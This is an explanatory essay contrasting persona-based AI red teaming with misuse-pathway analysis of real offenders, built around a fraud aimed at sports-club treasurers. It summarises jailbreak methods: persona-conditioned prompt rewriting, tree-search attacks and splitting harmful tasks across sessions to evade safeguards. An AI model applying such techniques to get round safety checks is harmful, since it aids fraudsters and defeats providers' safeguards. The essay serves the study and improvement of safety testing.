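# Modelling AI misuse from real offender behaviour instead of imagined attackers

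## What is the difference between an attacker persona and a misuse pathway?

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to commit a crime or do other deliberate harm. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to find out in advance how much their models would help with it. A common method is to have a tester or another model act as an attacker and to record how the model under test replies. This attacker is often an invented character, called an "attacker persona". Criminologists tend to study what real offenders have done, from the first preparation to the harm, and look for points at which somebody could have stopped them. A "misuse pathway" is a sequence of this kind in which AI helps with some part, and it includes all the steps that involve no AI.

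Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The practice came from the military and spread to cybersecurity. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a cybersecurity red team as simulating an adversary's attacks so that defenders learn how to protect a system in real use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming narrowed when applied to AI, from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in a single model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concludes from existing practice that AI red teams mainly want coverage, meaning a view of every kind of harm a model might produce. A team with that aim will try many harmful requests and need not care much whether any criminal would make them.

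Safeguards are a provider's measures against misuse: training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, checking identities, and banning users. Red teams usually score them by attack success rate. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) computes this as the share of attempted attacks that get an unsafe response from the model, as judged by a second language model.

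That rate does not measure whether the response was useful to a criminal. Uplift is how much more an offender can do with the model than with the other means available. If a web search finds the same instructions in a minute, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the model's answer looks. Sinha and colleagues report the criticism that research on evading safeguards often skips this comparison. Developers do consider uplift for the most serious risks. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

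Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into smaller requests, each of which may look harmless. A safeguard that examines one request at a time may then find nothing to refuse. In August 2026, Cisco Talos researchers published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs (records of what users typed) from attackers' own computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reported from the study that criminals had used decomposition to defeat the safeguards of commercial AI tools. A tester who sends only single, plainly harmful requests will not discover this weakness.

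### Four things that pass for a persona

The invented attacker is easy to confuse with several similar concepts. They differ in who creates them, who their audience is and what evidence supports them.

An attacker persona is a character with a motive, a skill level and a background. A human tester can play the persona by typing what that character would type. For example, a retired fraud investigator might spend an afternoon posing to a chatbot as a small-time swindler. The realism of the performance depends on how much the tester knows about swindlers.

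Automated red teaming instead gives the persona to a language model, which writes the test prompts. Deng and colleagues wrote four characters by hand (a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor) and had a model rework stock harmful requests from each one's point of view. They used the characters to vary the tone, motive and pretext of the prompts, not to imitate criminals, and aimed to find weaknesses that a fixed list of attack styles would miss. They acknowledge that automated personas only approximate real human perspectives, and they built a second tool in which human testers write their own personas.

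A threat-actor profile describes a known attacker, or a known type, from evidence about past attacks. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a digest of a year's complaints about internet crime, includes a short profile of the groups behind most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. They are organised criminal enterprises based in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. They make contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon move the victim to a messaging platform. AI companies can also build profiles from their own records. In *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, matched the behaviour of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Profiles have their own bias, since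 they describe only the offenders whom somebody noticed, and Anthropic kept only the accounts on which it had enough detail. Still, other investigators can check a profile against the facts, which they can't do with an invented persona like the yoga instructor.

A cover story is the false identity or purpose that an offender invents to get a model's help. For instance, a fraudster might tell a chatbot that he runs a small club and needs to remind a colleague about a bill. Testers sometimes need both a persona and a cover story, because they are playing a swindler who claims to be somebody else. If the tester leaves out the cover story and openly asks for help with a fraud, the model's decision is much easier. Only records of real offenders' prompts can show how often they lie to models.

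### One fraud, looked at in two ways

Since at least 2017, fraudsters have targeted small sports clubs by writing to the treasurer in the chairman's name and asking for a payment. Police call the wider type payment diversion fraud or business email compromise. In *Payment Diversion Fraud?*, Shilland and Baguley describe how criminals impersonate others and create or amend invoices. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion.

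South East Swimming's *Beware important note on financial scams for clubs* describes an attempted fraud. A swimming club's treasurer received an email, apparently from the chair, saying that a £1,600 payment had to go out that day. When the treasurer asked what it was for, the fraudster said it was for servicing pool equipment and supplied bank details. The treasurer thought the message read oddly and checked with the chair, who had not sent it. The club lost no money.

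To test a chatbot against this fraud with an attacker persona, a red team might invent a thirty-year-old man who is in debt, writes poor English, and needs an email that will make a volunteer treasurer pay at once. A tester or a prompt-writing model puts the request to the chatbot in character and in many variations, and a judge marks each reply as harmful or not. The red team learns how often the chatbot will write the email for such a person. This is useful because a refusal may delay or deter an offender, and the team can easily repeat the test on every new model.

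An analyst of the misuse pathway starts well before the email. The fraudster has to learn who the club's officers are and how to reach the treasurer. This can take very little work. In an Australian case in Motorcycling Victoria's *Email scam targeting sporting clubs*, the whole board's roles and contact details were public. The fraudster also needs an email address that passes for the chairman's, and a bank account that can receive the money without being traced to its real user. After sending the email, the fraudster has to answer the treasurer's questions and may send a reminder a day or two later, as in the cases in Herts Cricket's *Cricket club email scam*. Then the fraudster has to move the money before anyone recalls it. The receiving account may involve a second crime. When the FBI traced a payment of over $1.3 million that a Missouri home buyer had sent to a false account in March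 2025, it found that the account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

The analyst next considers which of these steps AI changes, and the most obvious is writing. Motorcycling Victoria pointed to broken English and a lack of detail as signs of the fraud, but a language model can write grammatically and add as much plausible detail as the fraud needs. It can also reply when the treasurer has questions. A telephone check gives less protection than it did, because criminals use cloned voices to authorise transfers by phone, according to an FBI warning reported in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. AI makes less obvious difference to finding officers' names on a public website.

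The uplift across the whole fraud is hard to measure. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts losses from business email compromise involving AI at $30.3 million, about one per cent of the total for that crime. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the FBI counted a case only if the person complaining mentioned AI, and the victim of a well-written email can't tell whether AI wrote it. But the fraud worked before chatbots existed. South East Swimming also recounts how a youth football club in Reading lost more than £28,000 in four payments, a case the press reported in 2017. Its treasurer was expecting such a request because the club was planning to spend on its facilities. Good timing seems, from this account, to have mattered more than the quality of the writing.

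Last, the analyst looks for whatever would stop the payment. At the swimming club, it was a question to the chair. The advice that South East Swimming passed on to clubs includes a rule that two people must approve each payment, so a fraudster would have to deceive both. Sophos' *Sports team nearly paid a $1.25m transfer fee to cybercrooks* retells a British government report in which a false email persuaded a leading football club to nominate a new account for a £1 million payment, but the club's bank flagged the transaction. Even a completed transfer can sometimes be reversed. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 incidents of various kinds of fraud, and they froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. The typical victim should not expect those odds, because the procedure depends on a fast report with full details of the transaction. All of these measures can work without anyone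 knowing whether a machine wrote the email.

### A harmful answer and a completed harm

A red team that scores only the chatbot's reply does not measure what happens between a phishing email and a victim's loss. Heiding and Lermen (2025) went a little further than most in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sending 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Every one of those emails would count as a harmful answer. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked the link, or about one click for every 22 emails. The link led to a page that explained the study, so the experiment cannot show how many of the twelve would have lost money. One of them, a retired physician of 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

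The emails could still be harmful. A fraudster who can send thousands of them at almost no cost can tolerate a low rate of success, and the volunteers may have been warier than usual because they knew they were in a study about email. But the result does mean that an attack success rate and a rate of completed harm are different quantities, and that nobody can convert one into the other without knowing the steps in between.

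Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites, where the attacker uses the output rather than in the model. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024, they argued that a phishing email is an ordinary email. The malice is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. The treasurer fraud fits their argument even better because it needs no link, and the same words are innocent if the chairman sends them. Narayanan and Kapoor held the same position a year later in Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They do accept that a model should refuse to produce content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children, and that a provider who reviews hundreds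 of requests from one account can judge the account's purpose far better than a model can from a single request.

In reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* grants many of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that the choice depends on the case. Much of this dispute is about facts, and in 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute essay noted a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. Prompt logs and company records such as those of Cisco Talos and Anthropic have since begun to provide some of that knowledge.

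Whether persona tests resemble what real offenders do with AI is a separate question from where safeguards prevent harm along a misuse pathway. A test with a realistic persona could cover a step where a refusal would not affect the outcome, while a test with a crude persona might happen to cover the step on which the whole crime depends.

Testers can also combine the approaches. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes one such programme in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* Experts play criminals while colleagues identify the critical stages where AI could help a crime succeed. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams base threat-actor profiles on intelligence about real attacks and revise them often. They would still allow speculation about attacks nobody has seen yet, which no profile of past offenders could contain.

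## What do persona-based red teams test?

Automated red teaming rewrites prompts, with or without personas. A program takes a harmful request (a "seed prompt") from a public list, and a language model rewrites it many times in search of a version that gets a harmful answer from the model under test. RainbowPlus, one such program, varies each seed by category of harm and style of attack. PersonaTeaming also varies who is supposed to be asking, such as a yoga instructor or a political strategist.

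### How PersonaTeaming rewrites a request

Deng, Kim and colleagues built the first version of *Persona Teaming* (2025) on RainbowPlus, and a larger study followed in 2026. They took up to 150 seeds from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and wrote two types of persona. The "red-teaming experts", such as the strategist, have a job, a professional background and some habits. The "regular AI users", such as the yoga instructor, have more demographic detail, including religion, political views and wealth. None of the four hand-written personas is a criminal.

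A seed about discrimination, for instance, became a question about a political campaign when rewritten in the strategist's voice. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the seeds, answered the resulting prompts and acted as the judge. Each condition ran for 200 rounds of ten rewrites, or 2,000 prompts.

Testers can keep one persona throughout or have the program generate new ones. To generate one, a model invents a character to suit the seed, such as a "copyright violator". Deng and colleagues then use the judge model to score the new character and the current one from 0 to 1, based on background, behaviour, skills and whether the character offers a fresh angle on the request. The program keeps the character with the higher score, or the new one if they tie, so that the search doesn't settle on one character. The score doesn't depend on who makes such requests in real life.

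The 2025 paper reports an improvement of up to 144.1% in attack success rate over RainbowPlus. This is the relative gain from the best persona, the historical revisionist, which raised the share of successful prompts from 11% to 28%, or by 17 percentage points. (The rounded rates would give 155%, so the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones.) The 2026 study repeated the test on six GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

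| Condition | GPT-4o (2025) | Mean of six models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 15.3% |
| With the historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% |
| With the political strategist | 18% | about 21% |
| With newly generated experts | 23% | 22.3% |
| With newly generated ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% |
| With the stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% |
| With the yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% |

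Across six models, the largest gain fell to 68%, and the two hand-written ordinary users did worse than no persona. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive and matching skills raise the success rate, while demographic details mostly make the prompts more varied. Two hand-written characters of each type are limited evidence for this. On GPT-4o, the gap between the two experts was ten points, twice the gap between the strategist and either ordinary user.

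The revisionist's success may also be due more to a tactic than to the character. The 2025 paper attributes it to one framing that the character's prompts shared, and RainbowPlus already included that framing among its attack styles. A persona that makes the rewriting model use an effective tactic every time will raise the success rate, even if the prompts don't reflect another person's perspective.

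The 2026 study also observed 11 professional AI testers. They spent ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten minutes using a menu of harm categories and attack styles, and half an hour using personas they wrote themselves. All but one wrote a persona about themselves, with plenty of detail about hobbies and background. Their personas of other people focused more on skills, and one tester invented a spy who spoke three languages. The testers held back more when the persona was "I", which one said felt too close. They had no offender data to work from and, as one would expect, drew on their own lives and on fiction.

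All 11 testers were surprised by some of the prompts their own personas produced, and several valued even unrealistic ones as a source of ideas. Testers who edited the generated prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Both correlations are weak evidence, because the researchers recruited the testers through their own contacts and everyone used the three methods in the same order. The paper is also inconsistent about the tester who wrote the most personas, reporting no successes in one place and describing a successful attack in another.

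Some of the testers' complaints were more directly about realism. One said that most of the rewritten prompts read like an outsider describing a group. Three wanted the tool to include cases their own teams had collected from real incidents.

### Six attackers at once

Researchers at IBM and Trinity College Dublin developed Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting, or PCAP. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to train defences with the results.

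PCAP builds on an older search method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning. An attacking model proposes several rewrites of a harmful request, the model under test answers them, and an evaluator model scores each answer from 0 to 10. The program keeps the most promising prompts and the attacking model rewrites them, for up to ten rounds or until an answer scores 10. In its main experiment, PCAP runs six of these searches in parallel, each with its own persona. A language model writes the personas using software that makes up demographic details. Another model restates the harmful goal to fit each persona's life story, and each persona also receives two tactics from a list of twelve. All six searches stop once one succeeds.

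The main target was GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and the test used 50 harmful goals from AdvBench, another public list. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacking model, adding personas raised the success rate from 57.7% to 97.3%. The size of the increase depended heavily on the attacking model. Kimi K2.5 went from 94% to 100%, while a small model from IBM's Granite family went from 41% to 98%.

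Most of the rise occurred even without personas. When Morasso and colleagues gave the Llama attacker the list of tactics but no personas, its rate went up by 34.7 points, compared with 39.6 for the full method. Personas mainly increased the number of different prompts that worked for each goal, by 1.42 on average. The extra searching also raised the number of queries needed per goal, from 56 to about 90 for Llama and from 37 to 169 for a mid-sized Granite model.

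Working prompts can also be used to harden a model against attacks of a similar kind, at least for some models, without anyone collecting data on offenders. Morasso and colleagues used 300 of them to train three smaller models to refuse such requests, which took between three and nine hours on a single graphics processor. In tests on 400 adversarial prompts from HarmBench and 400 harmless ones, the models caught 26% to 36% of the adversarial prompts before training and 96% or more afterwards, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. PCAP's renewed attacks gave more mixed results. In one pairing, the success rate against a Granite model dropped from 100% to 33.7%, but Llama 3.1 8B improved only marginally.

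### What an attack success rate counts

PersonaTeaming's 28% and PCAP's 97% don't show that PCAP is the stronger attack, because PersonaTeaming counts successful prompts and PCAP counts achieved goals. A goal counts as achieved if any one of many prompts works. Of the 6,740 candidate prompts that the Llama attacker produced in the PCAP experiments, 437 (6.5%) succeeded against GPT-OSS 120B. Similarly, in PersonaTeaming, the historical revisionist persona succeeded with 28% of prompts, but 78% of its rounds of ten contained at least one success.

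Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the general problem. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, which has a definite meaning only once the tester has specified the range of harmful goals, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack. The number of tries is one of those conditions. If a prompt has a probability p of success on each try, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

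1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 392, this comes to 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival. Their attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the rival had one.

Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, and collected 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Most of the specialised attacks in an earlier study of that model had scored below 60%. Any method that makes many attempts should therefore have to beat plain repetition. PCAP makes more attempts than its baseline, which may explain some of its gain, but the tactics produced most of the gain before the parallel searches were added.

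The judge introduces another error. Suppose that the true success rate is α, that the judge correctly flags a share TPR of the harmful answers, and that it wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge can be right 80% of the time on each of two models and still make one look considerably safer, even though both give harmful answers half the time. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second model, the measured rate is 46%. The same distortion can arise between two attack methods if one of them draws answers that the judge tends to misclassify.

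In the PCAP experiments, GPT-OSS 120B graded its own answers. One person checked a subset, and their agreement with the model was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That agreement is respectable but leaves considerable room for error in the 97% rate.

A test can also go wrong by starting with requests that aren't harmful. The 160 requests came from a study by Chu and colleagues, who had intended each one to break AI companies' usage policies, but some asked about things like how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. PersonaTeaming also has doubtful cases, such as a published success in which the model argues, in the voice of the stay-at-home mother, for keeping a gun at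 home despite legal restrictions. A developer may well want the model to decline, but it is hard to name a crime that the answer would help someone commit.

None of the papers on PersonaTeaming or PCAP measures uplift, or even checks whether the answers are correct, so a model that gives a fraudster useless advice in a cooperative tone can score as badly as one that gives useful advice.

These problems matter less when the red team only wants examples. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof". One harmful answer, once a person has confirmed it, shows that a weakness exists, however rare such answers are. The persona experiments have produced many such examples, and they give good evidence that varying the framing and tactics uncovers more of them than a narrower search does.

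### Do the personas resemble offenders?

Morasso and colleagues claim that their personas are realistic as well as varied, and they expect PCAP to find failures that are more likely to occur in real attacks. Their evidence doesn't establish this. The personas are built from made-up demographic details and text generated by a language model, and the goals come from a stock list. None of the four papers, two on PCAP and two on PersonaTeaming, compares its personas with court files, prompt logs or the records of banned accounts. The papers also don't use prompt logs to learn which cover stories offenders actually use, and they don't deliberately vary the attacker's skill, which other researchers have done.

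In cybersecurity, this would count as a serious omission. Sinha and colleagues, whose paper appeared before PCAP, argue that AI red teams seldom do practical threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, why and how. They list common failures: testing the model alone, ignoring easier routes to the same end, and imagining attackers instead of using intelligence about real ones. They also report the criticism that research on evading safeguards pursues small gains in attack success rate and neglects downstream effects.

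One review covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the groundwork that cyber red teams do before an attack, such as scanning the target system and analysing its vulnerabilities. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component.

Sinha and colleagues argue mainly that, because red teaming is expensive and real attackers take the easiest route, a team should concentrate on weaknesses that are both dangerous and likely to attract an attacker. A persona test gives no estimate of that likelihood. For hacking, a team can estimate it from shared catalogues of techniques and from organisations that exchange intelligence. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these resources were designed around traditional cybersecurity risks, and they advise red teams to consult specialists about other harms, such as psychologists on psychological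 harm. A red team interested in the swindler who writes to club treasurers would have far less information to draw on than one interested in hacking.

The defence of personas is that they are meant to test safeguards, not to predict misuse. Deng and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that they want to check whether a model's safeguards hold when the same request comes in the voice of a rural retiree or a non-native English speaker. They describe a persona's identity as "part of the test condition, not part of the threat model". If a model refuses one person but helps another who wants the same thing, the developer has a fault to fix, even if no criminal has found it yet.

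This is a good answer where the aim is to find faults, but it doesn't help a developer decide which faults to repair first, and it doesn't support PCAP's claims of realism. PersonaTeaming calculates diversity mainly from the overlap of words between prompts, and PCAP from similarities of wording and meaning. By those measures, a thousand varied requests for a phishing email could count as broad coverage, even though they would all cover the same step in the treasurer fraud.

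### Attacker personas in software security

Invented attackers predate chatbots and grew out of personas, the detailed portraits of typical users used in software design. Alan Cooper introduced personas in the 1990s because programmers who designed for "the user" kept changing their idea of that user to suit whatever they had built. In 2008, Steele and Jia proposed similar portraits of attackers.

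In *Here's Johnny*, Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues (2011) found the proposal intriguing but speculative. They warned that designers who rely on stereotypes may spend their effort on a super-hacker who will never attack the system. They developed a method for basing attacker portraits on evidence and tried it on webinos, a European project to run web applications across phones, computers, televisions and cars.

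The researchers collected court judgments, pleas and sentences from cases of online crime, and added a standard list of attacker types and anecdotes from security experts. They extracted 20 to 50 short statements for each character from this material, sorted them into groups on a whiteboard, and derived a trait from each group. They recorded the evidence for each trait and added a word such as "presumably" to show how certain it was. They wrote the character's story only after these steps. The six characters included an unskilled hacker with publicly available tools, a former employee who still had access to the system, and Irwin, a software developer who steals intellectual property. At a workshop, the designers used the characters to discuss which steps an attacker would or wouldn't take.

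Like a threat-actor profile, the Irwin persona can be checked but reflects only offenders who were noticed. Some of the evidence is also trivial, such as the statement that he has a quiet sense of humour. Atzeni and colleagues left out hackers who work for governments or organised crime because accurate information was scarce, though they recognised that these might be the most dangerous. Their evaluation was the workshop, which left participants clear about the attackers' motives and capabilities but did not test whether the software became safer. *Enhancing the construction of attacker personas in cybersecurity software designs* (Ilesanmi, Faily and colleagues, 2024), a more recent paper in the same line of work, also builds its characters from case law.

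At least one study, *Hybrid Thread Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020), has compared an attacker-based method with its competitors. In the 2016 fiscal year, the researchers tested three ways of identifying threats on two scenarios, aircraft maintenance and a drone swarm. STRIDE checks each part of a system for six kinds of threat. Security Cards prompt a team to brainstorm. Persona non Grata, the attacker-based method, has the team describe people who might misuse the system and then work out their targets and methods. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (2018), this method is meant to make the problem more manageable by giving the team a specific focus.

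Each method had a different weakness. STRIDE produced few false alarms, but its results varied from team to team. Teams with Security Cards found almost every type of threat, along with many that weren't real. Persona non Grata gave fewer false alarms and more consistent results, but it tended to find only some types of threat. A survey of twelve methods by the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon, recommends none over the others and bases the choice on the project's needs.

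The trial covered threats that people write down at the design stage, so it provides little evidence of how often a chatbot will give in to an attack. A similar narrowing has appeared in automated red teaming. When Deng and colleagues kept one expert persona for a whole run against GPT-4o, the diversity score of the prompts fell from 0.61 to about 0.5. With newly generated expert personas, the score was 0.62.

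## How do offenders choose their methods?

Software designers who read about Irwin, the thief whom Atzeni and colleagues pieced together from court records, learn more about who might attack them than about why such a person would pick one method over another. Criminologists explain that choice with the "rational choice perspective", which Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish set out in the 1980s after complaining that most theories of crime ignored the offender's own decisions. On their account, an offender wants something, such as money or revenge, and settles on the crime as an acceptable way to get it.

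Offenders are "rational" only in a modest sense. They choose with little time, patchy information and limited skill, so they rely on rules of thumb and settle for the first option that is good enough. *Simply criminal* (2011) found, for example, that a simple rule could predict how burglars judged whether anyone was at home. Offenders' goals don't have to be sensible either. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, follow the philosopher David Hume in treating reason as a means of getting what the offender wants with as few drawbacks as possible.

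### Why a crime suits some offenders and not others

In *Understanding Crime Displacement* (1987), Cornish and Clarke tried to explain displacement, in which a blocked offender moves to another method, target or crime. They introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, drawbacks and benefits of a particular type of crime. These include the skill and equipment the crime requires, how long it takes, whether it needs accomplices, the danger of arrest and the likely reward.

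The treasurer fraud and a street robbery both produce money, but they require different things. The fraudster never meets the victim and needs no physical courage, but does need convincing prose, a bank account that can receive the money, and some patience. A robber who needs cash tonight may lack all three, while a fraudster may be too frightened to rob anyone. Knowing that both are financially motivated therefore doesn't help much, and an analyst has to compare the properties of the crime with the resources and temperament of the people who might commit it.

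*The Reasoning Criminal*, a 1986 collection edited by Cornish and Clarke, separates "involvement" decisions from "event" decisions. Involvement decisions are about whether to take up a kind of crime, continue with it or give it up. People make them over weeks or years and draw on much information unrelated to the crime itself, such as debts, friends and job prospects. Event decisions, which people make during a single offence, are usually quicker and depend on the immediate circumstances. Bernasco's *Modeling Offender Decision Making with Secondary Data* lists some of the choices around an offence, including whether to act alone, when and where to act, how to travel, which tools to use and what to wear.

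A fraudster's use of AI can involve both long-term planning and quick decisions. Learning to work with a language model and paying for an account make sense only over many frauds, while deciding whether to use the model to reply to a suspicious treasurer takes a few seconds.

### What burglars notice

Researchers have tested these ideas mainly by studying burglary. In *Snowball's Chance in Hell*, Wright, Decker and colleagues (1992) describe finding 105 working burglars in St. Louis without help from the police or probation officers. They recruited them through a former offender who still had criminal contacts, and each burglar could recommend others. They took 70 of the burglars back to the site of a recent break-in and asked them to reconstruct it in detail.

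A person can be reckless about whether to commit a burglary (an involvement decision) and careful about how to do it (an event decision). In *Burglars on the Job*, Wright and Decker report that burglars often decided to break in because they needed money for drink and drugs, and that they rarely considered risk or punishment. Once inside a house, the same people were methodical. Wright (2001), in *Searching a Dwelling*, found that virtually all of them had a practised way of searching that aimed at the most cash and goods per minute, and that they stayed alert to danger while searching.

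Researchers have disagreed about how much skill burglars need to choose a house. *Residential Burglary* (1990) concluded that burglars are opportunists, based on 30 active burglars in Texas whom a researcher drove to houses they had burgled before. In a British study, *Expert decision making in burglars* (2006), Nee and Meenaghan interviewed 50 experienced burglars and found that 45 searched houses in a predictable pattern. Without prompting, 37 described the search as almost automatic. The two findings may be compatible, because a burglar who half-consciously sizes up houses on the way home can act on opportunities that other people would miss.

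Interviews can't settle whether burglars notice more than other people do, because offenders may exaggerate their skill. In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) therefore had people commit a simulated burglary on a laptop. They tested 56 experienced burglars in British prisons, 50 prisoners with no experience of burglary, and 55 men from the community. They recruited the community group largely through job centres and community centres with food banks, so that the groups would have similar backgrounds. Each participant explored a virtual street of five terraced houses, chose one, and took whatever they wanted from up to 159 items, though carrying more items slowed them down.

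| | Burglars | Other prisoners | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before entering a house | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose an end-of-terrace house | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered at the rear | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of the haul | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

Burglars differed most clearly from the two comparison groups in their choice of house. Two of the five houses were at the end of the terrace, so people choosing at random would have picked one of these 40% of the time, and neither comparison group picked them much more often than that. Burglars also covered more ground than non-offenders in about the same time. About a quarter of the burglars found the three most valuable small items, which were hidden in a filing cabinet, compared with roughly one in nine non-offenders.

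Other results are weaker than the paper suggests. Nee and colleagues report the difference in rear entry as statistically significant, with a 4% probability of so large a gap arising by chance, but their test statistic corresponds to about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The groups didn't differ significantly in the time they spent on any floor, and the claim that burglars concentrated on the bedrooms comes from comparisons within each group. The definition of "expert" was also partly circular, because one way to qualify was to sound knowledgeable during the virtual burglary, although the researchers required at least one other sign of experience.

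The burglars' haul was worth slightly less than the non-offenders', though the difference could easily be due to chance. Nee and colleagues attribute it to the non-offenders grabbing large, obvious things such as televisions, while the burglars searched for small things they could carry away unnoticed. The software counted a television's value but not the difficulty of carrying it down a street. If they are right, the non-offenders scored well by making choices that would have served them badly in a real burglary. An attack success rate can mislead in the same way if it leaves out the difficulties an offender would face in practice.

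### Can an outsider "think criminal"?

Non-offenders can guess some of what burglars notice. Nearly half chose an end house, and almost a third went in at the back. But these are broad choices among a few options, and non-offenders were worse at the details.

Even police officers, who deal with crime for a living, seem to have a limited understanding of what matters to burglars. Nee and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which researchers showed people photographs of houses and tested their memory for features that matter to a burglar. Young burglars did best, followed by other offenders, then police officers, then students. In a later experiment, experienced burglars, police officers and graduate students used eight cues to judge which of two houses a burglar would be more likely to choose. The burglars and the police both tended to base their choice on the most important cue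 that differed between the houses, while the students weighed all the cues together. But the police disagreed with the burglars about which cues were important, and their opinions were closer to the students'.

Paul Gill reviews research on criminal decision-making in *How Do Criminals Make Decisions?*, a guide published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. He begins by warning that police forces and policy-makers sometimes assume they can "think criminal", work out how offenders decide, and then make crime harder, riskier and less rewarding. He argues that the research is too inconsistent for that, and that officials too often rely on one influential study and overlook the rest.

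Across 15 studies, the share of offenders who planned their crimes ranged from 14% to 87%. Part of this variation comes from differing definitions, since some researchers counted a decision made in seconds as planning. The rest reflects real differences in behaviour. Offenders planned more when the crime was complicated, the target was well protected or they worked in a group, and less when they needed money or drugs quickly. Many studies found that the same person planned some offences but not others of the same kind.

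Offenders also disagree about security. Most burglars regarded an alarm as a deterrent, but a few took it as a sign that the house was worth robbing. In a survey of robbers about ten security measures, at least 30% agreed on only two, lighting and the presence of a police officer. Offenders often cared more about how well a measure worked than whether it was there. Shoplifters, for instance, paid attention to how a shop deployed its guards.

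Offenders don't always do what they say they do. In one comparison in the CREST review, 88% of drug dealers said they didn't deal in front of security cameras, yet they were 2.5 times as likely to sell on stretches of street that cameras covered. The authorities may have put cameras where dealing was already common, which would partly explain this. A tester who built a persona from interviews with those dealers would still have a character who avoids cameras.

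The review's opening warning concerns police forces and policy-makers, but it also applies to AI testers. A tester who plays a swindler is trying to think like a criminal, usually with less exposure to swindlers than a police officer has to burglars. The 11 professional testers whom Deng and colleagues observed drew on themselves and on fiction, so their guesses about offenders were probably poor.

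### When would an offender use AI?

The rational choice perspective predicts that offenders will use an AI model for a step in a crime when it offers a better combination of effort, risk and reward than their existing method. They may therefore keep their existing method even when a model could do the work.

How much a chatbot would help someone commit the treasurer fraud depends on what they would do without it. A fraudster who writes well and has used the same email successfully for years would gain almost nothing from a chatbot that could write an equally good one, and would have to deal with refusals and leave a record with a company that can ban the account. For a fraudster who has lost several victims because of poor English, the same chatbot removes the main obstacle. A gang that wants to write to thousands of clubs in six languages could use it instead of paying translators.

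Offenders are also likely to use AI more for some steps of a fraud than for others. A model can save them a lot of time or money on writing and translation, but it saves little on looking up a treasurer's name and does not help them get a bank account for the proceeds.

Uplift, or how much a model increases what an offender could do, does not always predict adoption. A model that offers great uplift might still find few users if learning to use it takes months or seems likely to attract the police. One that adds very little might be used by almost every offender because it is free and saves ten minutes. A developer who measures only uplift would miss this widespread use, which may matter less for any single crime but could add up over many.

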